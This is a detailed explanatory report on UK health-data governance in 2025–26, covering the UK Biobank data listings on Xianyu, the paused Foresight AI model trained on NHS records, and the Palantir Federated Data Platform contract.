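Between 2006 and 2010, volunteers for UK Biobank, a charity, went to assessment centres, answered questions about their health and lifestyle, let staff measure them and gave biological samples. They also agreed that the charity could follow their health through NHS records. The report of UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, which investigated the listings, sets out these terms (UK Biobank, 2026).

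The volunteers gave *broad consent*, which means they agreed to a type of research rather than a particular study. Here, the type was "health-related research in the public interest", by academics or companies, in Britain or abroad. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Broad consent suits a project like this one because nobody in 2006 could have listed the studies scientists would want to do in 2026. Researchers have published more than 18,000 papers using the data.

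The drawback is that volunteers let the charity decide who gets their data. Applicants don't need their own ethics approval, because UK Biobank's approval covers them. That approval dated from April 2021 and was due for review in the month the listings came to light, though the regulator had agreed to a six-month extension, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026).

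UK Biobank runs background checks on researchers and screens them and their institutions against sanctions lists. Even before the listings, medConfidential doubted that the charity looked closely enough at applicants. *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (medConfidential, 2026) points out that the public version of the application form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025, while applications to NHS England can be tens of pages long. One question asks applicants to confirm that their research is health-related, and the possible answers are "Yes" and "Not Sure".

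medConfidential also found an approved AI company that had two employees and a registered office at a house in California. It could not tell whether the company had received a copy of any data, because UK Biobank did not publish that information. A short form doesn't prove that the charity made bad decisions, but it does limit what the people making them could know.

### From downloads to a platform

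UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and let them download the data to their own computers. Each institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that required it to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended, normally after three years. At first, researchers received specific data to answer a specific question. From 2016 they could also get broader datasets to explore for new ideas, so a lost copy could expose more. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

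UK Biobank began developing its Research Analysis Platform in 2020 and opened it to all approved researchers in September 2021. Researchers log in to analyse the data on cloud computers in the UK. The charity built the platform mainly because the volunteers' whole genome sequences were too large to send out. Researchers could still download almost everything else.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default way to use its data and blocked downloads of its data files, with some exceptions. But researchers still had to download the tables and graphs they needed for their papers, and nobody checked those files. Someone could therefore modify a file of volunteers' records so that the platform treated it as the results of an analysis, and then download it. Only the rules and compulsory training discouraged this.

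UK Biobank nominally followed the Five Safes. It counted the contract as its safe setting and reviewed researchers' publications as its check for safe outputs. A published paper shows very little about what else the researchers took off the platform.

UK Biobank knew that its platform had no system to check outputs. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it had one. That was sensible, but the volunteers' other health data stayed on the platform without the same protection. Another large British study of volunteers already has an airlock, according to Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*. UK Biobank estimated that checking outputs by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to automate the work. It was still choosing suppliers when the listings appeared.

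### Data posted by mistake

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code so others can check the work. Some UK Biobank researchers accidentally included volunteers' data when they put their code on public websites such as GitHub. UK Biobank first noticed this in 2022 and found more cases as more journals asked for code.

The Guardian reported on the problem in March 2026. Collins (2026) replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, telling volunteers that only a small proportion of researchers had made this mistake. UK Biobank had made training compulsory, built a tool to check code before publication and begun to search the websites every day. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute counts hundreds of public leaks in a year. Both could be accurate, since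 UK Biobank had approved more than 20,000 scientists.

Collins also wrote that there had been no data breach and that volunteers had no cause for concern. But once data are on a public website, people who never signed a contract can copy them, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies.

### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April, a month after that reassurance, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could already download. Three appeared to offer data about individual volunteers.

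The listing in the email advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer and matched the seller's screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on it had used a colleague's login to export the data, then offered them for sale.

Much the same happened at Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had used a registered researcher's account to export the data. A contractor for UK Biobank obtained an extract of the listed data, which included some measures of health outcomes.

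Nobody has fully explained the other listing. It included a screenshot of coded identifiers that UK Biobank had given to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when staff examined the dataset itself, they found it had gone to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee's summary says UK Biobank believes someone exported the data from the platform in all three cases, but the report contains little evidence of this for this listing.

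Soon afterwards, another anonymous researcher accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using volunteers' data without permission. Staff traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not link a sample dataset from the informant to any particular project.

UK Biobank banned four hospitals: Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union. Alibaba took down the listings with help from the British and Chinese governments. Murray told the House of Commons on 23 April that Alibaba did not believe anyone had bought the data (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026).

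That is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't proof. Sellers advertise on Xianyu but deliver files by other means, so Alibaba may not know about every deal. UK Biobank's contractor managed to get data from a listing, and someone else might have too.

The committee also admits that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little chance to verify them. An outside risk expert the committee hired noted that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all of the listings. The charity might never have found out about them without the anonymous email.

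### What the data could reveal

The data did not include names, addresses, phone numbers, NHS numbers or exact dates of birth. UK Biobank also withholds rare occupations, doctors' free-text notes and the names of hospitals that admitted volunteers. It gives researchers a volunteer's location only on request, normally no more precisely than a one-kilometre square or a small statistical area.

The committee's chair, Bernard Taylor, wrote that the data contained no indirectly identifying information either. That claim is too strong, because the Guardian had needed only a few details to identify a volunteer.

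The UK Biobank report also says that, as far as the charity knows, nobody has identified a volunteer without that person's cooperation. It expresses this as fewer than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. The figure includes only cases that UK Biobank has heard about, so it doesn't measure the risk of being identified. Someone who recognises a neighbour in the data, or an insurer that recognises a customer, has no reason to tell the charity.

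The committee concedes elsewhere that research on re-identification lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and it wants new research that accounts for what the latest AI models can do with social media posts and other public information. Until someone does that research, the committee has little basis for calling identification unlikely.

The committee also sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on the volunteers' records to reproduce those records. If so, a researcher could carry data off the platform inside a trained model, and a checker looking for rows of patient data in the model file would not see any.

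### Why vetting and contracts did not hold

According to the lead researchers, the people behind two of the listings were not registered on the projects whose data they took. A longer application form or a stricter panel would not have stopped them, because they used the accounts of people who had already passed review. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password. This helps when a password is stolen, but less when a researcher willingly lets a colleague use their account.

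The contracts were with institutions and relied mainly on the threat of penalties. UK Biobank could ban a hospital and demand that it delete the data. A ban matters to a hospital that wants to do more research, but probably very little to a temporary employee who wants to make money, and it does not recover the data.

The contracts were hard to enforce even when no one had bad intentions. About 700 institutions whose agreements have expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data, and the last of them runs until April 2027. When an institution confirms deletion, UK Biobank has to either trust the confirmation or send auditors.

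Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, object to the unauthorised movement of the data rather than to commercial or international research as such. They conclude that oversight must continue after an applicant gets access, but UK Biobank already had some oversight of this kind.

Institutions had to declare in an annual report that they were complying with the contract, and the platform's supplier looked for unusual downloads after they happened. UK Biobank did not find the listings through either check. A data holder can supervise activity on its own system, but once researchers have a copy elsewhere, it mostly has to rely on what they report.

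### The nine recommendations

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all.

| Problem | What UK Biobank should do |
|---|---|
| Slow response | Alert a board committee within 24 hours of an incident (1), and be able to write to every volunteer on the same day (2) |
| Weak security and detection | Commission an outside security review (3), and set up a team to look for misuse and leaked data (5) |
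| Loose access rules | Review the whole access process, including tougher penalties for researchers (4) |
| Copies of the data | Get downloaded data deleted and audit the results (6), and stop anyone downloading volunteers' records from the platform (7) |
| Poorly understood risk | Commission research on re-identification with other data holders (8), and review how much risk the board will accept (9) |

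The two recommendations about copies matter most. The committee expects output checks to make a repeat of the incident impossible. The checks should make it much harder to export half a million records, but someone on a borrowed account could still read records and photograph the screen. Rocher prefers OpenSAFELY's approach, which would prevent this. He also points out that no audit can recover data that have already leaked online.

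Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster and acknowledges her own interest in the matter, thinks the recommendations may be too strict. She told the Science Media Centre that some image models take months to develop and run, which isn't feasible on the platform, and that this work will stop unless researchers can do it elsewhere. AI developers who want to train large models on scans would face the same difficulty. About 200 institutions have exemptions from the download ban, but most of these exemptions expire at the end of 2026.

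The committee's report is fairly frank, but the committee was hardly independent. Its members included the chairs of UK Biobank's audit, access and ethics committees. Its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who had helped manage the response and was one of the executives the committee interviewed.

The government responded on 2 July with its own guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). It sets out how government-funded holders of genomic data should decide on applications, how users should access the data and what to consider when applicants are abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), major holders are expected under the guidance to use secure data environments and control international access. But the listings advertised tables of health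 data, and a study that holds such tables and no genomic data seems to fall outside the guidance.

### The closure and phased reopening

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April at the government's request, cutting off analyses that were still running. It told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May, but the closure lasted much longer, and some researchers reported that they had missed thesis deadlines or might miss them.

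In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) later announced a phased reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first. Staff would start checking a limited number of files by hand later in the year, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. All projects would get six extra months.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions for reopening the platform. Outside experts must confirm that it is secure, the bodies that supply health data must approve, and each project and institution must be up to date with training, annual reports and deletions. The last condition gives institutions that want to keep using UK Biobank a good reason to deal with their old copies of the data. The charity is also restricting uploads from untrusted sources, which could affect developers who want to upload a finished model for testing.

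The platform was still closed in mid-September. On 22 October, Collins said that an independent security firm had cleared it and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the NHS data controllers, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a meeting for researchers on 16 December about the staged reopening. UK Biobank expects its next release of new volunteer data in the first half of 2027, according to its page *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). A closure of at least six months makes having 80 people check files seem more reasonable.

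### Did the volunteers lose trust?

Very few volunteers left. Of the about 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact, 276 had asked to withdraw by 22 May and 158 had confirmed it. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals. By contrast, more than 1.3 million people opted out in about a month in response to the 2021 plan to collect GP records.

The volunteers had chosen to join, and many presumably still believe in the research. But withdrawal figures have some of the same weaknesses as opt-out rates. Another 109 people were undecided. Volunteers who withdraw also cannot be sure that their data will be removed from a copy UK Biobank has lost track of, so someone could reasonably be angry and still see little point in leaving.

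Much of the anger was about the delay in telling volunteers. UK Biobank had confirmed the source of the data by 17 April, but its full board heard only on 21 April. The charity then agreed with ministers to say nothing publicly before the statement to Parliament on 23 April. It began emailing volunteers five days later and sent the last letters on 7 May, so some people had heard the news two weeks before UK Biobank wrote to them. The committee found that this timing was the main cause of volunteers' dissatisfaction, and that their tone improved once the charity contacted them directly.

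Most of the experts who commented welcomed the report. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher, praised UK Biobank's openness, and John Danesh, an epidemiologist, warned that excessive restrictions would delay discoveries that help patients. Both know UK Biobank well, but neither is independent of it. Swanton uses its data and is named on a patent partly derived from them, and Danesh sits on the committee that oversees access.

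Rocher's criticism concerns the consent itself. He says that from 2006 to 2021, UK Biobank assured people that it would share only anonymised data. Researchers received pseudonymised data, and at least one volunteer could be identified from it. If he is right about the assurance, the volunteers did agree to share their data with the world, but on the understanding that nobody could trace it back to them.

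## Foresight, an AI model trained on England's health records

UK Biobank had its volunteers' consent but lost control of their data. Researchers trained Foresight, an AI model that predicts patients' future illnesses, on the records of about 57 million people. Those records stayed inside NHS England's secure environment, but nobody had asked the patients for consent, and the GPs' organisations did not know that the project was using GP records. NHS England paused the project in May 2025 and has not restarted it.

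### How Foresight works

Foresight learns by predicting the next event in a medical history, the way a chatbot's language model learns to predict the next word in a text (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025, *Foresight*, researchers' slides).

Software first turns each patient's coded record into a sequence of tokens, the units a language model reads. Some tokens give fixed facts about the patient, some mark the date and the patient's age, and the rest are events, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a prescription. There are about 40,000 possible tokens. In training, the model predicts each next token and adjusts its parameters according to the error. To make a forecast, the model continues one patient's sequence many times, producing many possible futures. If 12 out of 100 of these include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12%.

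*Foresight* (2022) describes an early version of the model, built from the records of King's College Hospital, the South London and Maudsley mental health trust and a public American dataset on intensive care. A program picked out the diseases, drugs and other concepts in doctors' free-text notes, and the model learned the order in which these tended to appear. This method discarded the words around each concept, and the model started with no medical knowledge. *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (2024) aims to fix both weaknesses with Foresight 2, a biomedical language model.

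The researchers trained the national version's 243 million parameters from random starting values rather than building on an existing language model. They used only coded records, and training took four days on eight graphics processors. The model is tiny compared with commercial chatbots, but it shows that a secure environment can handle training at this size. According to *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, Amazon Web Services and Databricks supported the computing. According to the slides, industry partners could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions.

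The records ran from November 2018 to the end of 2023, according to Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). The size of the dataset is less clear, because the slides list 57 million people and about 8 billion events, while the poster lists 51 million people and 13 billion events.

The researchers also planned to evaluate the model inside the environment by comparing its predictions for about 1,500 diseases with what happened to patients during 2023, and in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection. They would test whether the model predicted better than a much simpler statistical method, and check the results separately by age, sex and ethnicity.

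### A collection for Covid-19 only

Foresight's GP records came from General Practice Extraction Service Data for Pandemic Planning and Research, a collection the NHS began in 2020. It takes the coded history of every patient in England who has not registered a Type 1 opt-out. The histories are detailed. UK LLC links health records to long-running studies of volunteers, and its *General Practice Extraction Service (GPES) Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR)* lists 261 million entries for the 202,817 people in UK LLC's extract, or nearly 1,300 each.

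The legal basis is a ministerial direction, the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, which NHS England says covers the collection and use of data for Covid-19 purposes only. But those purposes can be read broadly, because the pandemic delayed operations, changed how often people saw their GP and affected the treatment of almost every disease. A study of heart attacks or dementia can therefore count as Covid research if it examines the pandemic's effects.

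The Foresight team got the data through a programme on Covid-19 and cardiovascular disease, led by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of HDR UK. The programme had one umbrella agreement with the NHS, which independent advisers discussed at several meetings between 2020 and 2022. The GPs' representatives on the Profession Advisory Group advised on the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021.

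Individual projects had a shorter approval process. In *NHS*, the health minister Merron (2025) told Parliament that each one needed approval from the programme's own board and from the NHS representative on it. A later answer, on Parallel Parliament, lists about 70 projects and confirms that NHS England's independent advisers did not review each project.

Foresight received approval on 22 December 2023, according to its register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*. GPs' representatives had last advised on the umbrella agreement nearly two and a half years earlier, well before anyone proposed training a generative AI model under it.

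### The announcement and the pause

On 7 May 2025 the universities announced that they were training Foresight on NHS data. UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described this as data "from which personal information has been stripped away". The model might predict heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, which could help the NHS intervene early. The announcement included enthusiastic quotes from two cabinet ministers.

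The Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the BMA and RCGP, had not known that Covid-19 data from GP practices were going into an AI model. On 29 May it asked NHS England to pause Foresight and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England paused the project that day and told its data protection officer to investigate.

David Wrigley of the BMA objected that patients' conversations with their GP might "get fed to AI models" without full safeguards, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The RCGP (2025), whose members are responsible for these records as data controllers, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its scope.

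NHS England replied that the GPs' own advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, that only approved researchers could work in the environment, and that staff checked all results before release. This was accurate, but it didn't answer the complaint, because the group had reviewed an umbrella agreement and nobody had shown it Foresight.

NHS England's later actions suggest it had its own doubts about the approval process. By 5 June, it had told the researchers they could not start new projects under the agreement, according to the minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). It then sent the last eight pending projects to this group of independent advisers.

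The group supported four of the eight projects. It turned down the others mostly because Covid-19 was not central enough to them, according to NHS England's minutes of 12 June. One of the rejected projects would have simulated the detection and treatment of disease in the aorta, the body's main artery. The advisers also asked whether any of the eight involved AI, and wanted the data controller to know what people would do with any models after the projects ended. The group refused to support exactly half of the projects, not a majority as medConfidential has since written, but that is still a poor result for a process that was supposed to be equivalent.

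The row also worried members of OpenSAFELY's oversight board, because NHS England had just written to practices about extending that project beyond Covid-19. At a meeting on 4 June, they feared that the public would confuse it with Foresight and asked NHS England to make clear that the two were unrelated, according to OpenSAFELY (2025).

### Was it Covid research?

The researchers have a reasonable argument that Foresight was Covid-19 research. Early in the pandemic the NHS needed to know who was most at risk, but each model available then could be used for only one narrow question, such as estimating a hospital patient's chance of dying. A model trained on the course of every common disease might be used to answer new questions quickly in the next pandemic. It could also help measure how Covid-19 affected people with other illnesses, which requires data on more than Covid-19 cases. The project's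 full title includes "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and its planned tests concerned the disease's direct and indirect effects.

But the same register entry promises "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". It suggests using the model to screen patients for disease and to simulate clinical trials, and includes the aim of advancing the government's plan to develop British foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Only one of the three project aims listed in the slides mentions Covid-19. The others are to show that the NHS can train AI models at scale on national data, and to stimulate debate about how it should use those data.

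This is what the critics mean when they say the purpose had drifted, and their argument is the stronger one. Covid-19 was a real use of the model, but it is hard to believe it was the main reason for building it. The problem would arise with almost any foundation model. Purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, depends on researchers being able to say what the data are for, and foundation models are attractive because nobody has to decide this in advance.

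The advisers might still have accepted a narrower version of Foresight. They supported a project on stroke and dementia that included risk prediction, on condition that it focused on Covid-19. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential says that HDR UK never submitted Foresight to the advisers, and reasonably asks why.

### The other objections

In July 2025, medConfidential sent the Information Commissioner a complaint titled *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*. It argues that the umbrella agreement made sense in the emergency of 2020, when researchers deserved the benefit of the doubt, but that HDR UK kept using it for years afterwards as if it could do whatever it liked with the data.

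The first half of this is persuasive. An approval for a programme is only as good as the checks on what people later do under it, and here the programme itself ran the board that did the checking. The second half goes too far, because the NHS representative on the board could have blocked any project. If Foresight should not have gone ahead, NHS England is at least as much to blame as HDR UK.

The complaint also concerns opt-outs. The news site ZME Science reported that patients with a Type 1 opt-out were missing from the GP data, but their hospital records, vaccinations and other data could still go into the model. The national data opt-out did not apply because pandemic work was exempt. medConfidential accepts that the exemption was legitimate for real pandemic projects. If Foresight was not one, the exemption did not justify ignoring those patients' objections. The researchers could not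 have honoured the objections, since only NHS England knew who had opted out.

Patients could still be identifiable in the data, despite the claim that personal information had been "stripped away". NHS England replaces names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but leaves the dates of medical events. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows her children's birthdays could find her in the data, along with every diagnosis she has had.

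Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the data "anonymised" in the press release, but they were only pseudonymised. Data protection law, including the rule on purposes, therefore applied, though this doesn't make the project unlawful.

The researchers' best defence is the environment they worked in. Unlike UK Biobank's platform, it did not let people take away unchecked files, and the model stayed inside with the data. Luc Rocher, the Oxford privacy researcher who criticised UK Biobank, told New Scientist that data this rich was very hard to anonymise, so such models should stay under strict NHS control. Foresight did stay under that control, and medConfidential itself wrote that the model was in a "locked folder" and that the project "could have been done safely". It objected to how people had decided to go ahead, and questioned whether anyone had checked the finished model for personal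 data.

### What the Information Commissioner decided

The Information Commissioner looked into complaints from the BMA and medConfidential, but the findings do not appear to be public. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). NHS England does not seem to have published its data protection officer's review either.

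The only detailed account comes from medConfidential, which is not a neutral source. It says that HDR UK told the Commissioner it had made no decisions about access to the data. The Commissioner found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, so the complaint against HDR UK no longer applied. According to medConfidential, the Commissioner also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view, based on HDR UK's assurances, that the project was for Covid-19.

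If this is right, the decision is puzzling, because the June 2025 minutes name 16 universities as the data controllers under the agreement, including King's College London and University College London, where Foresight's researchers work. HDR UK is only the applicant. A patient who wanted to object would have struggled to work out whom to write to.

The Commissioner published its findings against the Royal Free, so other hospitals could learn from them. In Foresight's case, researchers who want to train a model on NHS records still don't know whether the regulator thinks data collected for Covid-19 can lawfully be used to train a general-purpose model.

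### The 2026 preprint

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model, now called Foresight-E. According to the passage medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions before the pause, including one on the full dataset, and had scored the versions' predictions. But they had not yet asked to export these results from the secure environment, so no one had checked them for release.

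medConfidential thinks this is damning. If no results had left the environment, it asks, what was the basis for the claims of success in May 2025? In medConfidential's view the researchers must either produce the checked results, admit that the press release was based on nothing, or admit that they had shown people results without the required checks. They do not appear to have replied publicly.

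They could partly answer this by pointing out that the announcement said researchers were still training Foresight and mostly described what it "could" do. But the publicity still went well beyond the evidence. NHS England's case study said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery", and it is hard to see how anyone outside the team could have known that.

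medConfidential also accuses the researchers of wanting to put an untested model into clinics, because the preprint discusses using such models in real time. This seems uncharitable, since the preprint also calls for "rigorous evaluation in real-world clinical settings" first.

During the pause, the researchers cannot access the secure environment to export the scores, so outsiders cannot judge whether the project was worthwhile. NHS England could let its staff check and release the scores without allowing any more training. The scores are summary figures of the kind that secure environments release every week.

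### GP data for UK Biobank

In February 2026, while Foresight was on hold, then health secretary Wes Streeting issued a direction that lets NHS England pass GP records from the same pandemic collection to studies whose participants have consented. HDR UK (2026) names UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England as the studies that would benefit.

Under NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026), someone acting for the participant can also give consent. If a person lacks the capacity to decide, a consultee, such as a relative, can advise that the person would have wanted to take part. The direction adds a purpose to the existing collection rather than creating a new one.

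UK Biobank had wanted these records for years, but GPs controlled them, and each practice could be held liable if it released them wrongly. UK Biobank says the new arrangement takes that responsibility away from thousands of GPs.

Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* reports that GPs' representatives had seen a draft and worried that it would erode patients' trust. The department answered that millions of people had explicitly agreed to share their data with these studies. Anna Steere of Understanding Patient Data called the change "pragmatic" and said it would not affect anyone outside the studies, in comments the Science Media Centre collected.

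medConfidential (2026) claims that the health secretary can now reuse every patient's GP data in whatever way he wishes. That is not what the direction says, because NHS England can pass on only the records of people who have agreed. But the government had promised everyone in the collection that it was for Covid-19 only, and it changed that promise with a new direction, over GPs' objections. Another health secretary could add another purpose in the same way, and the next one might not require consent.

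### Does consent cure a change of purpose?

For the volunteers, it largely does. The rule on purposes is meant to protect people from uses they didn't expect, and someone who joined UK Biobank expected it to look at their medical records. They may not have expected the records to come from a pandemic database, but few people would mind that.

It doesn't help volunteers with a Type 1 opt-out, because NHS England doesn't have their GP records to share. Some of them presumably registered the opt-out to stop uses they hadn't agreed to, but it also blocks this use, which they did agree to.

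The volunteers' consent also doesn't cover the other patients whose records are collected. NHS England gathers the records of nearly the whole population, but the new service needs only those of the volunteers. This makes little difference to other patients while NHS England is collecting the data for Covid-19 anyway. But if the Covid-19 work ended and the collection continued just for the new service, it would be much harder to justify, and the obvious alternative would be a separate collection limited to people who had agreed.

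Consent does not keep data safe either. Two months after the direction, UK Biobank's volunteers learned that their data had been listed on Xianyu. Their GP records were not in the listings because output checks had to be in place before those records could be shared.

Nobody could have asked 57 million people individually for consent to train Foresight, and a model trained only on volunteers would have lost the coverage of ethnic minorities and rare diseases that the researchers gave as a reason for using national data. The researchers could instead have asked the health secretary for a direction that named AI training as a purpose, shown the project to the GPs' representatives and left out everyone with a national opt-out. This would have taken longer, and the GPs might have said no. But the researchers would have had the argument before training the model, when they could still change the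 plan.

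## Palantir and the NHS Federated Data Platform

Foresight's critics objected to what researchers did with patients' records, but critics of the NHS Federated Data Platform object at least as much to its supplier, the American data firm Palantir. The software connects records held by hospitals and NHS planners. Palantir is not allowed to train its own AI models on those records, and its critics have not shown that it misused any. But NHS England wrongly described who could see the records and claimed benefits it could not prove. In November 2026 ministers announced that the contract would end in March 2029.

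### What the platform does

A hospital may keep its waiting lists, theatre bookings and bed numbers on separate systems, so a manager with a free operating slot has to search several of them to find a patient who is ready. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes the platform as an overlay that gives staff a single view of these systems without copying everything into one central database. Each hospital trust and each integrated care board (the local body that plans and buys care) has its own version and is the data controller for it. NHS England runs a national version.

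Staff use the platform through separate tools, such as one for surgery lists and another for discharging patients. NHS England has also run vaccination programmes on it. According to NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, the platform is for care and planning and "will not be used for external research", which belongs in secure data environments.

NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years from March 2024, but NHS England committed to only the first three years. It could then extend the contract by two years, and then twice more by one year each.

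### What Palantir may do with the data

NHS England first published the 586-page contract with most of the section on protecting personal data blacked out, as Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) reported. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, took legal action, and a fuller version appeared in March 2024. The trade paper HSJ found no "smoking gun" in it and wondered why NHS England had been so secretive. The data protection section largely confirmed that Palantir is a data processor, not a controller.

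According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir's only right is to provide the platform to NHS users. It cannot sell the data, even if anonymised, or use it to develop new products, "for example by training an AI model on NHS data". Some critics read a phrase about uses "necessary to provide products or services" as a loophole for AI, but MedBound Times' *Palantir and the NHS* finds little support for that reading in the original contract.

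These limits cover the data but not everything Palantir's engineers learn on the job. Martin Wrigley, an MP who campaigns against the contract, told a hearing in June 2026 that the contract was the first he had seen that covered "know-how", and that all of it belonged to Palantir. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute said at the same hearing that the company would have gained valuable knowledge of how the NHS works, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An AI developer could likewise benefit from working inside a hospital without training a model on its records.

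### Who could see identifiable records

One part of the platform, the National Data Integration Tenant, receives records that still identify patients, including data on cancer waiting times. NHS England removes the identifiers there before using the data elsewhere. Its data protection impact assessment, which sets out who can see the data and what could go wrong, described access to identifiable records as limited to NHS staff. The National Data Guardian and the Information Commissioner's Office reviewed the assessment.

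In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on internal papers that contradicted it. NHS England had agreed to create an administrative role that would let outside contractors see identifiable data, according to *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* (Horton, 2026). On 3 June the National Data Guardian, Dr Nicola Byrne, said her office had not known that contractors had such access.

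NHS England admitted the error and apologised in its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the whole tenant so they could support it around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access limited to particular projects. NHS England says that engineers do not routinely look at patient data, and that it reviews the access logs every month and suppliers' administrative access every three months.

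Three is not many, and a system of this size needs somebody with that kind of access. But Byrne and the Commissioner's staff, who were supposed to check the arrangements, had based their advice on a false description of them. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told MPs that the correction "did not change who has access to the data". That was true, but it did not address the problem with the advice.

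On 28 July, the National Data Guardian (2026) wrote that she could not verify NHS England's claim that suppliers needed this access for technical reasons. Her office has no power to investigate. When Wrigley asked, an official confirmed that the team that audits the logs is also part of NHS England. An outside auditor would clearly be better.

### The claims of benefit

Ministers and Palantir said the platform had helped more than 100,000 extra patients get operations. NHS England had compared hospitals' performance before and after they adopted the tool. But a hospital might also have hired surgeons or recovered from the pandemic in the meantime.

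According to Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform*, the campaign group Foxglove obtained figures for each hospital, which showed that about 30% of those using the scheduling tools were carrying out fewer procedures than before. Like the national total, these figures don't show whether the tools helped or did harm.

Shorter waiting lists are also hard to interpret. Matt Hennessy, who represented NHS chief data officers at the June hearing, said that hospitals use the platform to find people on the list who have died or already had treatment. Removing them shortens the list, but the remaining patients are not necessarily seen any sooner.

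On 6 June NHS England added a warning to its methods page that it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect". The Office for Statistics Regulation looked into the figures after complaints from the public and journalists. NHS England agreed to put the warning on the main benefits page, encourage clear labels on before-and-after comparisons in public statements, and prepare a schedule for publishing results by trust. The regulator also said it expected any figures ministers cited to be clear and accurate.

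Foxglove's *Email your MP about Palantir's NHS contract* says ministers repeated the claim about operations at least eight times in Parliament after NHS England added the warning. Campaigners have exaggerated too. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) says the regulator called one of the government's figures "misleading", but the regulator's statement does not use that word.

The platform may still be useful. Hennessy said that hospitals that had relied on spreadsheets were benefiting from it, while better-equipped ones often already had similar tools. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but its final report is not due until 2029.

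### From the 2027 break to the 2029 ending

The first three years of the contract end in March 2027, and NHS England had until December 2026 to give notice. Two committees of MPs urged the government to leave the contract at that point. On 3 June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) called the public sector's reliance on the company an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee wanted the NHS to build a replacement itself or find a British supplier.

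The Health and Social Care Committee wrote to Gill on 9 July. According to Computer Weekly, its letter described "serious mistrust" of the platform among the public and doctors and warned that this could deter people from sharing their data. The committee also thought other tools could provide the same benefits.

Tom Bartlett, who used to lead NHS England's work on the platform, told Computer Weekly that the hearing behind the letter was unfair because Wrigley had questioned witnesses as a guest member of the committee and the outside experts were not close to the platform. The complaint about Wrigley's role is reasonable, but the committee's doubts about the benefits rested on a limitation that NHS England had acknowledged.

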